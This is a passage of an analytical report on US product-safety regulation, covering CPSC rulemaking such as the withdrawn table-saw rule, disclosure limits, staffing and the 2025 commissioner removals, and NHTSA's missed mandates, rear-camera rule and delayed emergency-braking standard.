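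- any voluntary standard already in use is inadequate or unlikely to attract substantial compliance;
- the benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs;
- the rule imposes the least burdensome requirement that would adequately reduce the risk.

Roney had already expected the commission to weigh benefits against burdens, so the cost comparison was a smaller change than it looks. The least-burdensome test is more demanding because the commission has to study the remedies it rejects as well as the one it chooses, while an opponent needs only one plausible cheaper alternative. Congress also kept the substantial-evidence test, so a challenger can attack every required finding.

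According to the Congressional Research Service, the commission issued about 40 mandatory rules and bans under the Act between 1972 and 2018, most of them before the 1981 amendments. So it issued fewer than 20 afterwards, including four under a simpler procedure that Congress authorised in 2008. The commission therefore issued at most about 15 rules under the full 1981 procedure in 37 years, fewer than it issued in its first nine years, even with the slow offeror process.

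Part of the fall in rulemaking was intentional, because Congress wanted the commission to rely mainly on voluntary standards. The commission helps to write many of these, but it cannot penalise a company just for ignoring one.

### Table saws, 2003 to 2025

A table saw has a motor-driven blade that sticks up through a flat table. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) estimates that these blades sent about 30,000 people a year to emergency departments between 2010 and 2021. A more detailed study of injuries in 2017 estimated that about 2,800 amputations occurred that year.

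| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| April 2003 | Petition for a standard | |
| October 2011 | Advance notice | 8 years 6 months |
| May 2017 | Proposed rule | 5 years 7 months |
| November 2023 | Revised proposal | 6 years 6 months |
| September 2025 | Withdrawal | 1 year 11 months |

The petition came from Stephen Gass and others connected with SawStop, a company whose saws carry an electrical signal on the blade. A finger touching the blade changes the signal and triggers a brake, which stops the blade and makes it drop. The commission proposed that a saw must cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe moving towards the blade at one metre per second. Deeper cuts are much more likely to need serious medical treatment. The commission did not propose to require SawStop's device.

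The commission estimated in 2023 that the rule would prevent or lessen about 49,000 medically treated injuries a year, with net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. It assumed the technology would be 90 per cent effective, partly because SawStop had reported more than 7,000 activations without a severe injury. SawStop stood to gain from the rule, but the commission found that benefits would still be well above costs if the technology were only 70 per cent effective. The National Consumers League (2023) said the commission had never proposed a rule projected to save more or prevent more injuries.

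Manufacturers argued that their voluntary standard was already working. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which writes the standard, had required an improved blade guard since January 2010. The commission's 2017 study seemed to support the manufacturers, because it found the risk of injury seven times greater on saws with the old guard. But if the new guards made saws seven times safer, replacing half of the old saws should have cut injuries by about 43 per cent. Hospital data showed no significant fall, even when most saws in use were the new type. Many users removed the guards to see the blade better or make certain cuts. The commission had the stronger case here, although it had not checked whether people were using their saws more.

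UL also held votes in 2015 and 2016 on adding SawStop-type protection to the voluntary standard. The commission's staff supported the change, but both votes failed.

The industry's objection on price was more serious. The commission expected the cheapest saws to more than double in price, to $400 or more. Prices of portable bench saws, which made up about 79 per cent of sales, could rise by $285 to $700. Some people would keep their old saws or use other tools that might be more dangerous. The Small Business Administration has an Office of Advocacy, which represents small companies in rulemaking. Its *CPSC seeks comments on its proposed safety standard addressing blade contact injuries* (2023) cites the commission's estimate that redesigning and retooling would cost $100,000 to $700,000 per model. The next month, the Office of Advocacy (2024) warned that most, if not all, small manufacturers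 would stop making table saws.

The office had suggested letting companies sell unprotected saws if they also offered protected ones. Many woodworkers, including some SawStop owners, also wanted a choice. Roney had written in 1978 that people who accept a risk with accurate information about it may be acting reasonably, and the danger of a table saw is fairly obvious. The commission replied that people also touch the blade when tired or distracted, or when the wood jerks. Under the least-burdensome test, it would have had to show that giving buyers a choice would not reduce injuries enough.

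Patents were another obstacle. In January 2017, after SawStop complained of patent infringement, the US International Trade Commission barred Bosch from importing a competing saw. Critics said the rule would give SawStop a monopoly. The Consumer Product Safety Commission answered that two patents had expired and that another company, Felder, had developed a different system. But the critics had a point, because Felder offered its system only on a saw that cost more than $25,000. The commission admitted that the existing suppliers might have considerable market power for a time. It proposed to give manufacturers three years to comply, instead of the usual maximum of 180 days, but it had no authority to make SawStop license its patents or to control prices.

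The Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' association, also questioned whether the test was repeatable, as car makers had with the crash-test dummy in 1972. In December 2023 it asked for 60 more days to comment, and the commission allowed 30. Feldman (2023), in *Statement of Commissioner Peter A. Feldman on Proposed Table Saw Rule*, would have allowed all 60. He pointed out that information about the patents had only just entered the record, and that a court ruling required the commission to disclose the injury data it relied on. Consumer Reports (2024) wanted the commission to finish the rule as soon as it could, noting that table saws injured about 87 people a day.

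By August 2025 Feldman was acting chairman, and the commission announced it would drop the rule. CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* criticised regulations that impose unnecessary costs, restrict consumer choice or reduce competition. These were real objections to the table-saw rule. In the CPSC's press release, Feldman also spoke of protecting American manufacturers from foreign competitors. That argument fits table saws less well, because overseas factories already made most of them. ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws, off-road vehicles* reports that consumer advocates called the decision "politics and cruelty".

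The withdrawal notice in the government's official journal, the Federal Register (2025), took effect on 29 September. Congress had told the commission to withdraw a proposal if it determined that the rule was not reasonably necessary or not in the public interest, but the notice contains neither determination. The commission's stated reason was that it no longer intended to issue a final rule, and it added that any future attempt would need a new proposal. The commission had spent years gathering evidence for the findings it needed to issue the rule, but it dropped the rule without publishing any comparable analysis.

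The delay had other causes besides the 1981 procedure. The commission took more than eight years to publish its first notice, and new leadership ended the project. But because the procedure was so long, the rule was still unfinished when the leadership changed, as many of Joan Claybrook's rules at NHTSA had been in 1981.

The same history supports part of the argument for voluntary standards. UL's requirement for better guards took effect almost two years before the commission's first notice, although injuries did not fall. Companies may also be more willing to follow a standard they helped write. But the Congressional Research Service notes that voluntary standards can also take years, because the parties have to reach a consensus.

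### What the commission may tell the public

An agency that cannot issue a rule quickly can still warn people about a product. Section 6(b) of the Act limits how the commission may do this when the public could easily identify the manufacturer. The usual steps are:

1. At least 15 days before publication, the commission sends the company a summary of the information and invites its comments.
2. The commission takes reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate, that releasing it is fair, and that its release serves the purposes of the Act. The company can insist that its comments appear with it.
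3. If the company says a document is inaccurate and the commission disagrees, the commission gives at least five more days' notice.
4. The company can ask a federal court to block the release. If the commission requests a fast decision, the court must rule within 30 days.

A company could therefore delay a warning by about seven weeks even if it lost at every step. The commission can shorten the notice periods by publishing a finding that public health and safety require it. The restrictions do not apply if the commission has gone to court over an imminent hazard, has good reason to believe that the product breaks a mandatory rule, or is releasing information from a formal proceeding.

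Congress gave more protection from disclosure to the reports that companies must file when they learn that their product may be dangerous. The commission can publish these reports only if it has issued a formal complaint, accepted a written settlement, obtained the company's consent or found that public health requires disclosure.

Section 6(b) also makes the shortage of mandatory rules more harmful. It restricts what the commission can say publicly about a product. The restrictions loosen when the product seems to violate a mandatory rule, but not just because it violates a voluntary standard. So when the commission defers to a voluntary standard, it gives up one way of warning the public quickly.

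The commission's first warning about infant inclined sleepers, which hold a baby at an angle, did not name the Fisher-Price Rock 'n Play. According to Public Citizen's *Consumer Agency Is Severely Hamstrung and Underfunded, Unable to Properly Protect Consumers*, the commission warned only that "inclined sleep products" might be linked to infant deaths, so parents who owned a Rock 'n Play had to work out for themselves that the warning might apply to them. The public learned only later that investigators had linked the Rock 'n Play and similar products to 73 deaths. A clearer warning might not have prevented all of those deaths, since some of the babies may have died before the commission could have issued one.

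Under Section 6(b), the commission can overrule a company's objection and defend its decision in court, so Public Citizen overstates the law when it says the section gives manufacturers "an effective veto". The commission could also have published a health finding about the sleepers and named the product sooner. But a vague warning avoids the dispute, which makes it tempting for a small agency. Public Citizen describes such warnings as the commission's usual way around the law.

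Section 6(b) can reasonably be defended, because a government warning can ruin a company even if it is wrong, and the company may know of errors that the commission's staff have missed. Pool slides show how sensitive buyers can be. Sales fell by 42 per cent between 1973 and 1974, and the commission's staff thought uncertainty about the coming standard might explain as much as half of the drop. Congress also required the commission to retract a false statement as prominently as it had made it, though a retraction may not bring customers back.

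This defence is much weaker when the product may be killing infants, because a company can recover from lost sales. It is still sensible to require the commission to check its facts in such cases, but it can do so without letting the manufacturer delay publication.

In 2008 Congress ordered the commission to set up a public database of reports of harm from consumers, doctors and government bodies, and exempted those reports from the restrictions in Section 6(b). The commission normally sends each report to the manufacturer within five working days and publishes it within another ten. The manufacturer can add comments or point out errors, but an unproven claim of inaccuracy delays publication by no more than five days. The exemption does not cover the hazard reports that companies file about their own products.

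## The Consumer Product Safety Commission's money, staff and independence

The commission's rulemaking procedure would be demanding even for a large agency, and the commission has been small for most of its history. It had more than 800 full-time employees in 1980 and about 400 in 2007. The number rose to 546 by 2024, but the commission planned for only 459 in 2026. Since 2025 it has also lost much of its independence from the president.

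### Staff and budgets since 1980

After complaints from business leaders, the Reagan administration cut the commission's staff sharply. Claims Journal, an insurance news site, reported in July 2007 that later budget limits had forced further reductions, to less than half the 1980 level. The first cuts came at about the same time as the 1981 amendments, in which Congress required more analysis for each rule.

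Staff numbers rose again after the 2008 reform law. The table gives staff numbers from 1980 and budgets from 2024. Its last column shows the number of product types per employee, based on the roughly 15,000 types the commission oversees. The constant-dollar figures are adjusted for an assumed inflation rate of 3 per cent a year.

| Fiscal year | Full-time staff | Budget | Budget in 2024 dollars | Product types per employee |
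|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | More than 800 | – | – | Fewer than 19 |
| 2007 | About 400 | – | – | About 38 |
| 2024 | 546 | $151.0 million | $151.0 million | 27 |
| 2025 | 534 | $151.0 million | $146.6 million | 28 |
| 2026 (requested) | 459 | $135.0 million | $127.3 million | 33 |
| 2027 (requested) | 459 | $135.0 million | $123.5 million | 33 |

The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from CPSC's *Performance Budget Request to Congress* (2025), and those for 2027 come from the National Consumers League's letter to the Senate (2026). The last column is only useful for comparing years, because estimates of the number of product types vary from 10,000 to 15,000 and many employees are lawyers, computer specialists or administrators who never examine a product.

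The figure of 459 is the number of posts the commission asked Congress to fund in May 2025, though news reports describe it as the estimated staff for 2026. According to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls And Recent Enforcement Actions*, a legal guide published in 2026, no current employee count was available.

The commission's staff can shrink even when its budget stays the same, because pay rises. The commission expected to save $15.975 million by cutting 75 posts, or $213,000 a post. At that average, 534 employees would take up about three-quarters of a $151 million budget. If pay rose by 3 per cent and the budget did not, the commission would have to find another $3.4 million, the cost of 16 posts. Staff fell by 12 between 2024 and 2025, when the budget was flat. Rising pay may also explain why, in 2007, a White House spokesman could answer complaints about the shrinking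 staff by saying that the commission's budget had grown throughout George W. Bush's presidency.

### What a small staff can check

Much of the commission's preventive work takes place at ports. Its software scores incoming shipments by how likely they are to break a safety rule, and its investigators examine the riskiest alongside customs officers. Some hazards, such as lead in a children's product, are invisible, so technical staff have to test each sample. Extra port investigators therefore achieve little if the laboratory can't keep up.

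The commission's targets for 2026 show which work it chose to protect when it planned for 75 fewer people.

| Work | 2025 target | 2026 target |
|---|---|---|
| Import examinations | 38,500 | 51,000 |
| Examinations of low-value online orders | 10,500 | 14,500 |
| Annual reports on deaths and injuries from particular hazards | 13 | 8 |
| Voluntary standards improved with staff help | 20 | 16 |
| Packages of analysis to support rules | 15 | 6 |
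| Cases with a preliminary finding within 85 working days | 75% | 70% |

The commission planned to increase port inspections by a third despite having a smaller staff, and to do less of the work that leads to new standards. It expected its remaining rulemaking to focus mainly on rules that Congress had ordered, along with any the White House requested. This choice is defensible if most of the danger comes from imports that break existing rules, but it does nothing about products that no rule covers.

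The plan also implies 111 import examinations per employee, up from 72. Staff could reach that number by moving to the ports from other jobs, by choosing shipments better or by spending less time on each one, and the target doesn't distinguish between these. The commission hoped software would help, including machine learning that looks for new hazards in the text of accident reports. The CPSC also listed several types of laboratory test equipment that had degraded and needed replacing, and described its funds for such purchases as limited.

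The commission does little checking away from the ports. In fiscal 2024, before the latest cuts, it carried out about 1,000 inspections, surveillance efforts and checks on recalls, or one for every 15 types of product. It relies on companies for much of its information. A manufacturer, importer or shop must tell the commission immediately if it has information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or carries an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Companies often learn of a problem first, so this duty would make sense even if the agency were large. But a company that reports a defect may have to pay for a recall, and a regulator with few investigators is less likely to catch a company that doesn't report.

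Companies must also report when a certain number of lawsuits over serious injuries or deaths from a product are settled or won by the plaintiff. FOX6's *Product safety warning system concerns* describes a Consumer Reports investigation that found the commission rarely learns of these lawsuits. Consumer Reports blamed shortcomings in the law, so more staff alone would not solve this problem.

The commission, short of money and staff, also uses a Fast-Track programme. A company that immediately stops selling a suspect product can start a recall without the commission deciding whether the product is a substantial hazard. This gets products out of shops quickly and saves staff time, but only when companies come forward.

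### The 2007 toy recalls

In 2007 companies recalled large numbers of toys, including Barbie and Polly Pocket products. The Center for Public Integrity's *Failure to protect consumers from unsafe products* says the toys put millions of children at risk and raised serious questions about the commission's oversight.

That year Congress was providing for three commissioners instead of five, and one seat was empty. By July the commission had gone six months without a quorum and could not issue product standards, order recalls or fine companies. President Bush's choice for chairman, Michael Baroody, had withdrawn in May because some Democratic senators objected to his career as a lobbyist for manufacturers. Thomas Moore, a commissioner since the 1990s, warned that many employees were looking for other jobs because they had "no confidence the agency will continue to exist".

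The missing quorum probably mattered less than it seems, because the commission negotiates most recalls with companies and seldom orders one. But it weakened the commission's position in those negotiations, since companies had less to fear from refusing.

It is harder to say how many of the toys a larger staff would have stopped. The Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008* concluded that the loss of staff and resources had made the commission less able to do its job. But it also described weaknesses in the law. A company that had to remedy a dangerous product could choose whether to repair it, replace it or refund the price, and the commission could let in imports from companies that had not met its inspection and record-keeping requirements. More inspectors would still have worked under the same rules. The recalls are good evidence that the commission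 was failing to keep dangerous toys out of shops, but weaker evidence that a lack of money was the main reason.

The commission's staff had been shrinking for a quarter of a century, but Congress undertook a major reform only after parents had reason to worry about toys their children already owned.

### The removals of 2025

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, three of the five commissioners were Democrats whose terms had not expired. On 8 May, the White House emailed two of them, Richard Trumka and Mary Boyle, to end their appointments immediately. The third, Alexander Hoehn-Saric, got no email, but officials prevented him from doing his job. The 1972 law allows a president to remove commissioners only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the emails alleged neither.

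The three sued, and a federal district court in Maryland reinstated them in June. In July the Supreme Court let the removals take effect while the case continued. InkFreeNews' *Supreme Court Lets Trump Remove Consumer Product Safety Regulators* (2025) reports a complaint that the reinstated Democrats had been reversing their Republican colleagues' decisions. It also reports that Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing separately, suggested the Court might eventually overturn *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that allowed Congress to protect such officials from removal.

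The Court did so in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, by a 6–3 vote. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court counted writing binding rules, deciding cases within an agency and suing companies as executive power. The ruling directly covers only the Federal Trade Commission, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission also writes binding rules and takes companies to court. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules FTC Commissioner Can Be Fired* (2026) predicts that the president will win the case over its commissioners too.

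The democratic argument for the ruling is that voters can hold a president responsible for what an agency does but have no comparable power over a commissioner. The dissenters, and Justice Neil Gorsuch on the winning side, countered, however, that Congress might never have given these commissions such broad powers if it had known the president would control them. Gorsuch added that to take the powers back, Congress would now probably need enough votes to override a veto.

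The commission's independence had never protected its budget. The removal clause was in force during the cuts of the 1980s and the decline to 400 staff. It did protect commissioners who disagreed with the White House, so they could vote against a decision and publish their reasons.

### One commissioner, then three

The removals left two Republican commissioners, acting chairman Peter Feldman and Douglas Dziak. Together they could act as a quorum for only six months. In August 2025 they voted to delegate nearly all of the commission's powers to the chairman, and Dziak resigned the same month. Feldman said the delegation would keep the agency's safety work going, a reasonable concern given what the commission was unable to do in 2007. But the commission then operated for about a year with one member, two short of its normal quorum. By early 2026 no court had ruled on whether this was legal.

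Feldman was the only commissioner left when the commission published the September 2025 notice that ended the table-saw rule. The notice also withdrew two proposals on off-road vehicles and a proposed ban on certain aerosol dusters, which are cans of compressed gas used to clean keyboards. The commission knew of more than 1,000 deaths from inhaling the gas between 2012 and 2021, and had estimated that the ban would bring net benefits of $1.93 billion a year. It had also cancelled its guidance on the monetary value of preventing a death, which set a higher value for children, because it said the guidance inflated the benefits of rules. Future rules may therefore look less worthwhile even if the product is equally dangerous. Feldman might have made the same decisions with colleagues present, but they could have dissented.

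The lack of a quorum stopped much of the commission's work in 2007, but in 2025 it left one person in charge. The Congressional Research Service suggests that after *Slaughter*, Congress could still limit a president's influence by requiring a quorum, or a supermajority that includes members of the other party. Neither rule would achieve much if members could hand their powers to the chairman before leaving. Congress could ban such delegation, but then a few vacancies could again stop the commission from ordering a recall.

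The administration's 2026 budget also proposed to abolish the commission as a separate body and move its work to the Department of Health and Human Services under a new assistant secretary. According to the Toy Association's *US Department of Health and Human Services Budget Confirms Plans to Absorb* (2025), the department attributed the $16 million saving to efficiencies in administration and support. In the commission's own budget request, however, the whole saving came from cutting 75 posts, and plans for the efficiencies were to follow once Congress had approved the move. Congress has not passed the necessary law, and the administration repeated the proposal in its 2027 budget. In May 2026, 139 organisations and individuals asked Congress to reject any such restructuring.

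When Mondaq's guide appeared, Congress had not enacted the smaller budget for 2026 either. The commission was still funded by continuing resolutions, temporary laws that keep agencies running when Congress hasn't agreed on a full budget. If staff numbers fell as far as the commission had planned, the administration made the cut without waiting for Congress to approve it.

The Senate filled two of the empty seats. Mondaq (2026) reports that the president's first nominee, William Hewes, got no Senate vote, and that the nominations of Karen Sessions and Brien Lorenze, already the commission's executive director, followed in February and June 2026. According to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026), the quorum returned when Lorenze took office on 8 September. All three members are Republicans, the most the law allows from one party.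 Dozens of consumer groups had objected that the president was choosing only from his own party. Common Dreams' *Consumer Groups Warn Trump Picks for Product Safety Agency Could Enable His* also reports their complaint that the president himself earns money from consumer products, including watches and sneakers.

The new quorum is not secure. Feldman's term expired in October 2026, and he can stay for up to a year unless he gets a new term. Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Nominates Peter Feldman To Serve As CPSC Chairman And Commissioner* (2026) reports that the president nominated him on 10 November for another seven-year term and as permanent chairman. The Senate had not voted when the law firm wrote three days later. Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, according to TV Technology's *Thumann Severs' FCC Confirmation Put on Hold*. If the Senate confirms neither Feldman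 nor anyone else, the commission will drop to two members in October 2027 and lose its quorum about six months later.

### What a record number of recalls shows

In November 2026 Consumer Reports published an investigation, *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken*, in which former employees said they feared the commission was weaker than ever. According to NewsChannel 5's summary, the commission had become smaller, slower and less open to the public. It had abolished the post of consumer ombudsman, a direct contact for families hurt by products, and rules on products such as portable generators had stalled.

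The commission's spokesperson replied that the agency had just had its most successful two years ever, with more recalls, public warnings and notices telling sellers to remove products than in any comparable period. He said critics were "measuring the wrong things". Gabe Knight, an analyst at Consumer Reports quoted by Scripps News, answered that countless types of product, including some linked to deaths, do not have to meet any specific safety rule. She called enforcing the existing rules important but "woefully insufficient".

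The commission's claim about its output is plausible. The Consumer Federation of America's *Online Marketplaces Are Fueling an American Product Safety Crisis* (2025) reports that the commission had issued 376 recalls and warnings by 18 September 2025, more than the record 369 in all of 2024. At that pace, the total for 2025 would be about 525. Issuing more notices with fewer people is an achievement, and each notice gives some owners a chance to stop using a dangerous product.

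The number of notices does not show whether the public is safer. The federation welcomed the notices but took the record as evidence that unsafe products were flooding into American homes. The count is as consistent with that reading as with the commission's, because it would rise if companies sold more dangerous products, if investigators found a larger share of them, or if the commission acted on smaller risks. Critics should be equally careful, because they could treat a high count as proof of a crisis and a low one as proof of weak enforcement.

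The total also counts recalls and warnings together. In a negotiated recall, the company offers owners a remedy. When a company refuses to cooperate, the commission may issue a warning, which can leave owners with advice but no refund. A recall of a few hundred lamps also counts the same as a recall of a million cots, so a larger number of recalls could easily cover fewer products. In fiscal 2024 the commission's 333 recalls covered 41 million products, an average of about 123,000 each.

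Announcing a recall also doesn't remove the product from people's homes. The commission aimed for a 43 per cent response rate to recalls in both 2025 and 2026. Even if it meets that target, more than half of the recalled products may still be in use or in storage. A successful safety standard avoids the need for a recall because the dangerous version never goes on sale.

Injuries and deaths are a better measure, though a slow one. The National Consumers League credits the commission with contributing to large declines, including an 80 per cent fall in crib deaths between 1973 and 2018. The commission's staff more than halved during part of that period. Some of the improvement had other causes, and an existing standard can keep preventing deaths with little further work, as the early car standards did. Injuries therefore won't necessarily rise as soon as the staff falls. Table saws and off-road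 vehicles last for years, so any harm from abandoning a rule in 2025 will take a long time to appear in the figures.

Those figures come mainly from the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System, which estimates national injuries from a sample of hospital emergency departments. The commission is rebuilding the system. In September 2026 the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published a letter objecting that the commission was pressing hospitals to hand over patients' names, birth dates and addresses, even for injuries unrelated to consumer products. The existing system had worked for decades without collecting identities in bulk, and fewer than one per cent of its cases led to a follow-up investigation. Fuller records might help the commission notice new hazards sooner. But hospitals take part voluntarily, and the commission needs data from both its old and its new hospitals to keep injury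 trends comparable from year to year.

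## Deadlines and simpler procedures as remedies

Congress has tried to fix weak implementation in two main ways. It ordered NHTSA to write particular vehicle rules, often by a fixed date, and in 2008 it gave the Consumer Product Safety Commission a shorter procedure for writing rules on cribs, high chairs and other nursery products. The shorter procedure produced rules much faster. The deadlines worked less well, because NHTSA usually faced no consequences for missing them.

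Specific orders from Congress still had advantages over the general power to set safety standards that it granted in 1966. Congress finally required airbags through such an order in 1991, and judges were less willing to overturn a requirement that Congress had spelled out.

### Twenty-two rules, six finished

Two transport laws, passed in 2012 and 2015, gave NHTSA dozens of instructions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, counted 22 after leaving out minor changes and rules that involved no real policy choice. According to GAO's *Traffic Safety* (2022), NHTSA had finished six of them by April 2022, all after their deadlines. A rule on seat belts in coaches was less than five months late, while one on electronic odometer records was nearly six years late. NHTSA had formally proposed seven of the other 16, was at an earlier stage with six, and had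 not started three.

GAO looked closely at five of the rules and found several causes, including the president's priorities. Between autumn 2017 and autumn 2020, 42 of the 47 rulemakings that NHTSA began were meant to reduce regulation. President Trump had told agencies to identify two existing rules for repeal whenever they proposed a new one. The president can fire NHTSA's administrator, so ignoring such an order is riskier for the administrator than missing a deadline set by an earlier Congress.

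Some rules were also hard to write. A side-impact test for child car seats required a new crash procedure and a new dummy, which NHTSA spent more than ten years developing. Congress had also given the agency more work without more money for rulemaking, which received only $23.8 million of the agency's $1.1 billion budget for 2021, 4 per cent less in real terms than in 2012. Lawyers who should have been finishing a rule on electronic recall notices were busy with the recall of Takata airbags.

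Poor planning made the delays worse. NHTSA set timetables for reviewing draft rules, but not for the years of research and drafting that came before. GAO recommended scheduling that earlier work too, and NHTSA agreed. In February 2026, GAO still listed three of its four recommendations as open or only partly met. A bill before Congress that year would require proper scheduling by law.

### The count in December 2024

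NHTSA's broader count also covers the 2021 infrastructure law. The figures below come from the agency's December 2024 *Rulemaking Status Report*.

| Law | Mandates completed | Unfinished | Share completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 17 of 21 | 4 | 81% |
| 2015 | 17 of 25 | 8 | 68% |
| 2021 | 4 of 11 | 7 | 36% |
| All three | 38 of 57 | 19 | 67% |

GAO's count of six completed mandates out of 22 under the two older laws can't be compared directly with the count of 34 out of 46 less than three years later, because the longer list includes the minor rules that GAO left out. A completed mandate also doesn't always produce a safety standard. NHTSA counts the 2021 mandate on car seatback strength as complete because it published an advance notice asking for information, which was all Congress required.

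But NHTSA did speed up. It completed 37 final rules in three years, and partly credited extra money in the 2021 law. The agency had about 600 employees when GAO studied it and 790 at its peak in 2024. By January 2026 it reportedly had 554, which was 30 per cent below the peak and fewer than before the expansion. For 2026 the administration requested 6.8 per cent less money than the year before, and Congress appropriated $23 million less than requested, according to the Congressional Research Service. There is no newer official count of the mandates. In February 2026 GAO was asking NHTSA when the next status report would appear.

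A deadline can't solve the technical problems that NHTSA gave as reasons for the unfinished rules. Congress wanted a tyre-pressure warning that owners could reset after rotating their tyres or fitting a different size, but that couldn't be reset in a way that stopped it detecting an underinflated tyre. NHTSA was still working out how to do both. Congress also ordered an alert for children left behind in the back seat, but NHTSA said that no effective technology was available yet on which to base a test. Its 2015 proposal to make child-seat anchors easier to use led to years of research on whether the test was objective and repeatable, a requirement that the crash-test dummy had failed to meet in 1972.

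Other delays are harder to excuse. Congress wanted tougher tests for truck tyres by October 2015. NHTSA had proposed some in 2010 and revised them in 2013, but in December 2024 it was still "considering next steps". *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*, an opinion piece in the truckers' magazine Land Line, defends some delays but calls this rule relatively uncontroversial and its lateness a problem.

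### Why nothing happens when a deadline passes

An agency that misses a statutory deadline breaks the law, but Congress rarely attaches a penalty, and manufacturers have no new duty until the agency issues a final rule. Someone has to sue to enforce the deadline. A court won't write the rule itself, but it can order the agency to act. Judges consider both the danger to the public and the agency's other work, and they usually set a new timetable.

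Congress can avoid this problem by putting the requirement in the statute. The 2015 law gave owners of recalled vehicles more years to claim a free repair. NHTSA missed the deadline for updating its own regulation, but the delay had no practical effect because the longer period applied anyway. Congress can also write a default rule that takes effect if the agency is late, as it did for hazardous waste in 1984. Both methods require Congress to know in advance what the rule should contain, which is easy when the rule sets a number of years but very hard when it specifies a crash test.

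### Ten years to a rear camera

In 2002 a two-year-old boy, Cameron Gulbransen, died when his father reversed over him in the family's driveway. Congress passed a law named after him that ordered NHTSA to improve drivers' view behind their vehicles, which in practice meant adding a camera.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 February 2008 | President George W. Bush signs the law |
| December 2010 | NHTSA proposes a rule |
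| 28 February 2011 | The deadline for a final rule passes |
| 2011 to 2013 | The Secretary of Transportation extends the deadline four times, finally to January 2015 |
| September 2013 | Parents and safety groups sue |
| 31 March 2014 | NHTSA issues the final rule |
| 1 May 2018 | All new light vehicles must comply |

The extensions were legal because Congress had let the secretary set a new date if he could not meet the old one, provided he told the responsible committees why. The deadline therefore required little more of him than letters explaining the delays. NHTSA sent a draft of the final rule to the White House budget office in November 2011, where it stayed until the department withdrew it for more study in June 2013.

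The parents and safety groups asked the Second Circuit to order the department to act. The department issued the rule the day before the judges were due to hear the case and nine months before its own latest deadline. The timing suggests the lawsuit helped, although the rule might already have been nearly ready.

Congress had also allowed up to four years between the final rule and full compliance. NHTSA used all of that time, so the rule took full effect more than ten years after the law. NHTSA estimated that cameras would save 58 to 69 lives a year once every vehicle had one. The final rule was 37 months late, so multiplying the delay by the annual benefit, as before, gives roughly 180 to 210 lives lost. That is an upper limit because manufacturers were already putting cameras in a growing share of their cars, and the rule accounted for only part of the benefit.

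### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. In November 2021 Congress ordered a standard for it on cars and light trucks, without setting a date for the rule or for compliance. NHTSA proposed the standard in June 2023 and issued it in May 2024. But it missed the two-year deadline that the same law set for a similar rule on heavy trucks. At least in this case, the deadline mattered less than how ready the technology was and how much the agency wanted the rule.

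Most new cars already had some form of automatic braking, but the standard required more than many of them could do. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles an hour, and must detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. It must also brake automatically for a vehicle at up to 90 miles an hour and for a pedestrian at up to 45. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. Large manufacturers had until 1 September 2029 to comply, and small ones had another year.

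The manufacturers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, and several companies petitioned for changes to the rule. NHTSA replied in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), clarifying the warning signals, correcting an error in one pedestrian test and denying the other requests. The association's president called the decision "disastrous" and said the rule would annoy drivers and make cars more expensive. On 17 January 2025 the association challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit. For decades NHTSA had mostly avoided such lawsuits by requiring little beyond what manufacturers already did.

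The judges never decided the case. Donald Trump took office three days later and told agencies to review recent rules. In February the department asked the court to put the lawsuit on hold, and nobody objected. According to the National Law Review, the department told the court in March 2026 that it was preparing a proposal to give manufacturers two more years.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA published a proposal to delay its automatic emergency braking mandate from 2029 to 1 September 2031 for large manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. The current dates remain in force until NHTSA issues a final rule. The text of the agency's press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, describes a notice of proposed rulemaking with 60 days for comment, but its headline presents the extension as settled, as do Land Line's *NHTSA*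 and FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*.

NHTSA bases its case on preliminary tests of 2025 models, in which current systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The press release gives no failure rates. In the notice, the agency worries that manufacturers might be unable to certify, and therefore sell, some vehicles in 2029. It also asks for data on unnecessary braking, which could cause a crash.

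Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of insurers and consumer, medical and police organisations, points out that the original rule gave the industry more than five years and that 90 per cent of new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking. The group also finds it odd that the same department is hurrying to approve self-driving cars, which depend on automatic braking.

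The figure of 90 per cent is weaker evidence than the advocates suggest, because a system that works in town traffic may fail at 60 miles an hour in the dark. But NHTSA's tests are also weak evidence for delay. The rule was supposed to make manufacturers improve their systems by September 2029, so 2025 models would be expected to fall short. NHTSA would have a stronger case if it showed how quickly the systems have been improving and why they can't meet the requirements by the deadline. It may have such evidence, and manufacturers can supply it during the comment period.

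If NHTSA's estimate of 360 lives a year is right, two more model years without the required systems would lead to about 720 deaths over the life of those cars. The number would be lower if some companies complied early, but they have less reason to now, because they plan new models years ahead and may expect the later date to become final. Similarly, manufacturers stopped preparing for passive restraints in 1981 once the government withdrew the requirement.

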